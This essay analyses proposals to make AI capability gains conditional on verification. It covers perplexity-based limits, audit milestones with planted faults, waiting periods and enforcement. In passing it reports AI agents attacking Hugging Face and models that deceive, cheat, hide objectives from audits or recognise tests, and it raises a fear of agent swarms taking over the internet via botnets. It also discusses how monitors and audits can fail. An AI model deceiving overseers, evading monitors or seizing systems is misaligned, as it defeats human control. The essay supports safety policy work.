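The strictest kind of restraint makes further gains in capability conditional on verification capacity. Developers set a limit on a chosen measure of capability and name a verification milestone, such as a monitor that catches a stated share of sabotage attempts. If a developer's models reach the limit before anyone has met the milestone, that developer stops increasing capability until someone does.

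Suppose a company's models would reach the limit in 8 months, and the required monitor would take 20 months to build. The company then has to wait for 12 months:

wait = time to meet the milestone − time to reach the limit,

or zero if the monitor is ready first. If AI speeds up the company's research so that its models reach the limit in 4 months, it waits for 16 months and goes past the limit on the same date as before. It can sell the model at the limit sooner, but only faster work on the monitor brings the next model forward. The rule therefore gives companies a commercial reason to pay for verification.

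While capability is held back, researchers can keep studying the models at the limit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this is why slowing down is worthwhile now and was not a few years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares a pause in 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because the models of the time could hardly deceive or cheat anyone, while current models can do both. He believes that if researchers had an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

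### Measuring capability by perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure for such limits. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* contains his argument and the scores of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of text that developers kept out of its training data. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln P over all the tokens, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

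Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the pretraining loss that researchers forecast from smaller models. OpenAI measures it on part of its own code. Pachocki doesn't say which logarithm he uses, so the probabilities below assume the usual natural logarithm.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
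| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further "transformative" abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki chose perplexity partly because the same test can compare models built years apart, whereas the benchmarks researchers used for GPT-2 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. Perplexity also measures progress in pretraining whether people or AI systems are responsible for that progress. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, considers it a better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. Developers can track the loss while they train a model, so they could stop a run when it reached the limit instead of discovering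 the model's abilities afterwards.

Pachocki expects current alignment audits to work less well as models approach the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and he expects the models to get better at recognising when they are being tested or trained. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone passes it. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He proposed no figure for the first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

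There may not be much time to choose one. The gap between 0.76 and 0.70 is smaller than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Pachocki also thinks AI systems could start producing a rapid series of improvements to pretraining as early as 2027, much as they suddenly began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to make the full acceleration safe.

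Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They set out two principles, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The first is that developers should have to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold, and that the criteria for the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor the models. The second is that there should be limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people might still lose control of a system they could not understand. Better verification could satisfy the requirement for safeguards, but it would not settle how much smarter than people AI should be, which Altman says society has to decide.

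### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity doesn't reflect most of the improvements developers make to a model after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because nearly all the progress in between came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed all of that progress. Any workable limit needs other tests alongside perplexity, as both OpenAI posts accept, and those tests can become less useful over time.

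Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because their tokenisers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-byte passage equally well, so that −ln P adds up to 20 for each. The first model's tokeniser splits the passage into 25 tokens, which gives a log-perplexity of 20/25 = 0.8. The second model's tokeniser splits it into 20, which gives 20/20 = 1. With a limit of 0.9, only the first company would have to stop. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens gives 0.2 for both. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, expects that companies may need to report a per-byte figure for this reason.

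Even a perfectly comparable score would be hard to interpret near the bottom of the scale. No model can reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest achievable score, or floor. If the floor is 0.5, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 has made 23 per cent of the possible improvement (0.06 out of 0.26). If the floor is 0.65, the same change is more than half of the possible improvement. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to correspond to large leaps in intelligence, so limits set at equal intervals on the scale could allow larger and larger leaps.

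Outsiders also can't repeat the measurement without OpenAI's permission, because the test text is the company's private code. Microsoft got permission and uses the same tokeniser, so it could report a directly comparable score for its MAI-2 Base model: 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reported that no other lab's figures were available. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the scores can't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish them. Mowshowitz mostly agrees, but thinks securities law may prevent Anthropic from publishing its scores until at least 14 December, because the company has just sold shares to the public.

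Companies now want a low perplexity, but under a binding limit, a company close to the limit would benefit from a score that understated its model's capability. It could leave code that resembles the test out of its training data, or move its effort from pretraining to later training, which the score doesn't measure. The limit would then need an independent test on text that companies couldn't prepare for.

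### A milestone that an unsafe model could pass

A milestone has to be precise enough that a company can't simply declare it met. One could read as follows, with invented numbers:

> No developer may train a base model to a log-perplexity below 0.70 until auditors have examined 130 models at 0.70, 30 of which have a planted fault. The auditors must find the fault in at least 27 of the 30 and raise a false alarm on no more than 2 of the other 100.

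The condition on false alarms is necessary because an auditor could otherwise find all 30 faulty models by calling every model faulty. The models must be at the limit so that a company cannot meet the milestone with small, easy ones.

A company could meet this milestone and still have an unsafe model. Suppose the auditors' best tool detects the traces that narrow training leaves in a model's activations, which Minder and colleagues found in their model organisms. The tool might score 30 out of 30 but miss a hidden objective that had developed gradually in the company's newest model, and the company would then go ahead.

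The company might also pass by luck. A method that really finds only 80 per cent of planted faults has about a 12 per cent chance of finding at least 27 of 30. If the company tries ten such methods and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.12)¹⁰ ≈ 0.7.

An outside body could reduce this problem by requiring the successful method to pass again on 30 new models. It would have to keep those models secret until the test, or developers would tune their methods to the models' particular faults.

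Meeting the milestone shows that the audit works on models at 0.70, but it also allows developers to train models below 0.70, on which nobody has tried the audit. Setting the next limit at 0.69 would keep this step small, but auditors would have to build 130 new test models for every hundredth of a point and would fall behind again unless they could build them quickly. Setting it at 0.60 would take less work, but developers would then rely on the audit far beyond the range in which anyone had tested it.

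The milestone is still useful despite these weaknesses. A company that couldn't find at least 27 of 30 planted faults would not be credible if it claimed it could find a natural one. Such a milestone is therefore better as a reason to refuse permission than as a sufficient reason to grant it, and a regulator could also require a safety case.

### Waiting periods and legal powers

Amodei's proposals rely more on time and on law. In September, he argued for slowing down because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors and OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to host embedded evaluators, democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress,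 and the United States to seek agreement with China.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News describes in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. They would also have to accept audits and embedded evaluators. The last two principles would hold back capability directly, and Anthropic has started testing a weaker version of the proposed waiting period.

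| Proposal | What starts the wait | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's limits | A model reaches an agreed perplexity | Developers meet a milestone in monitoring or understanding models |
| Amodei's waiting period | A company finishes a much more capable model and wants to use it to improve the next one | About 60 to 90 days pass, unless a regulator extends the period |
| Amodei's safety standards | A model reaches a capability level without matching safeguards, and a regulator blocks it | The company meets the standard for that level |
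| Anthropic's own trial | Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier | 14 days pass |

Amodei's safety standards are closest to the rule that makes verification a condition of progress. A waiting period is easier to enforce, because anyone can check whether 60 days have passed, but it ends whether or not anyone has learned enough. METR's investigation of AI-assisted research at Anthropic took 77 days, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. METR's three-week stress tests of company monitors would not fit into the 14-day trial. Anthropic can use the new model for security and safety research during that trial, but two weeks is too short for much outside verification.

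In the introduction to Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self improvement*, the economics writer Noah Smith says the biggest question in the debate about pacing is the use of AI to design better AI. Amodei's waiting period addresses this by adding time for human study before each model helps build the next one. By contrast, a perplexity limit applies regardless of how the developer reached that level of perplexity.

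Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to protect its weights better and improve alignment, and says it will wait longer if that work isn't finished. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts that audits will have any force unless someone specifies what happens when a company fails one. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

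### Whether to stop, slow down or continue

Yudkowsky would not accept such a milestone as permission to build superintelligence with present methods, because researchers can meet it only on systems too weak to overpower anyone. He and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, maintain that if anyone builds such a superintelligence, everyone dies. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they propose creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the transition. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since people already die of disease and old age, which superintelligence might prevent.

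About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, delaying it by a year would lead to 60 million preventable deaths, or 0.75 per cent of humanity. By this rough calculation, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, as would a less optimistic assumption about how quickly AI could end disease. The disagreement then depends on how much verification methods would improve during the year. The delay would be easy to justify if they improved as much as Amodei hopes, but if they barely improved, even a small loss of life would be too much.

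Others would continue to release models and learn from them. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for deploying less powerful systems first, so that society could adapt and developers would face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". This is still a good argument for models whose failures people can survive, and a capability limit needn't stop developers from working this way below it. In its more recent proposals, OpenAI effectively admits that iteration alone will not be enough above some level of capability.

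The US administration has resisted any restraints on AI development. CBS News and the Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Donald Trump had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Supporters of this position can argue that if the United States slowed down, a less careful country might take the lead. Amodei opposes a full stop partly because he shares this worry about authoritarian states, but he thinks the United States can restrain China by other means, such as export controls, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes. The argument about losing the lead is strongest against a long halt by one country, and much weaker against a wait of a few weeks or an agreement that includes its rivals.

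### Competition, enforcement and earlier pledges

A company that stops alone loses ground to competitors that continue. OpenAI says it paused its most capable models in September 2026 at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs applied similar standards. A shared limit would remove that disadvantage for every company that kept to it. Amodei points out that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need help from governments.

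Companies have made such proposals before. In May 2023, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, that companies might collectively agree to limit the growth of AI capability, but no binding limit followed. The founders also said that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

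Some later commitments became vaguer or weaker as models improved. OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, found that the new version did not yet specify what OpenAI would do if a model reached the Critical threshold. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally. In June it offered to slow down if every rival did the same, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says Anthropic would never have to keep that pledge. Promising to stop is easy while the limit is far away, and a company learns how much it would have to give up only when one of its own models reaches that limit.

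Tech Trenches is equally sceptical of Anthropic's six-week delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training start. Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before presenting it as a safety measure. Tech Trenches still believes something was postponed, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Mowshowitz reports that the same prospectus says the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

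The delays are evidence that companies will sometimes give up time, which a pure cynic would not expect. OpenAI's 11-day stop interrupted valuable work, and the METR evaluators embedded at Anthropic could in principle confirm when training began and whether staff kept to the 14 days. But both companies decided for themselves when to stop and what would allow them to start again.

A law could move that decision from the companies to a regulator, which would have to judge whether a company had really met a milestone and refuse permission if it hadn't. The regulator would need people who could build the 130 test models, run the audit without the company's help and recognise a method that had passed by luck. Few people outside the companies can do this work, so the regulator would have to start training its own staff years before a model reached the limit.
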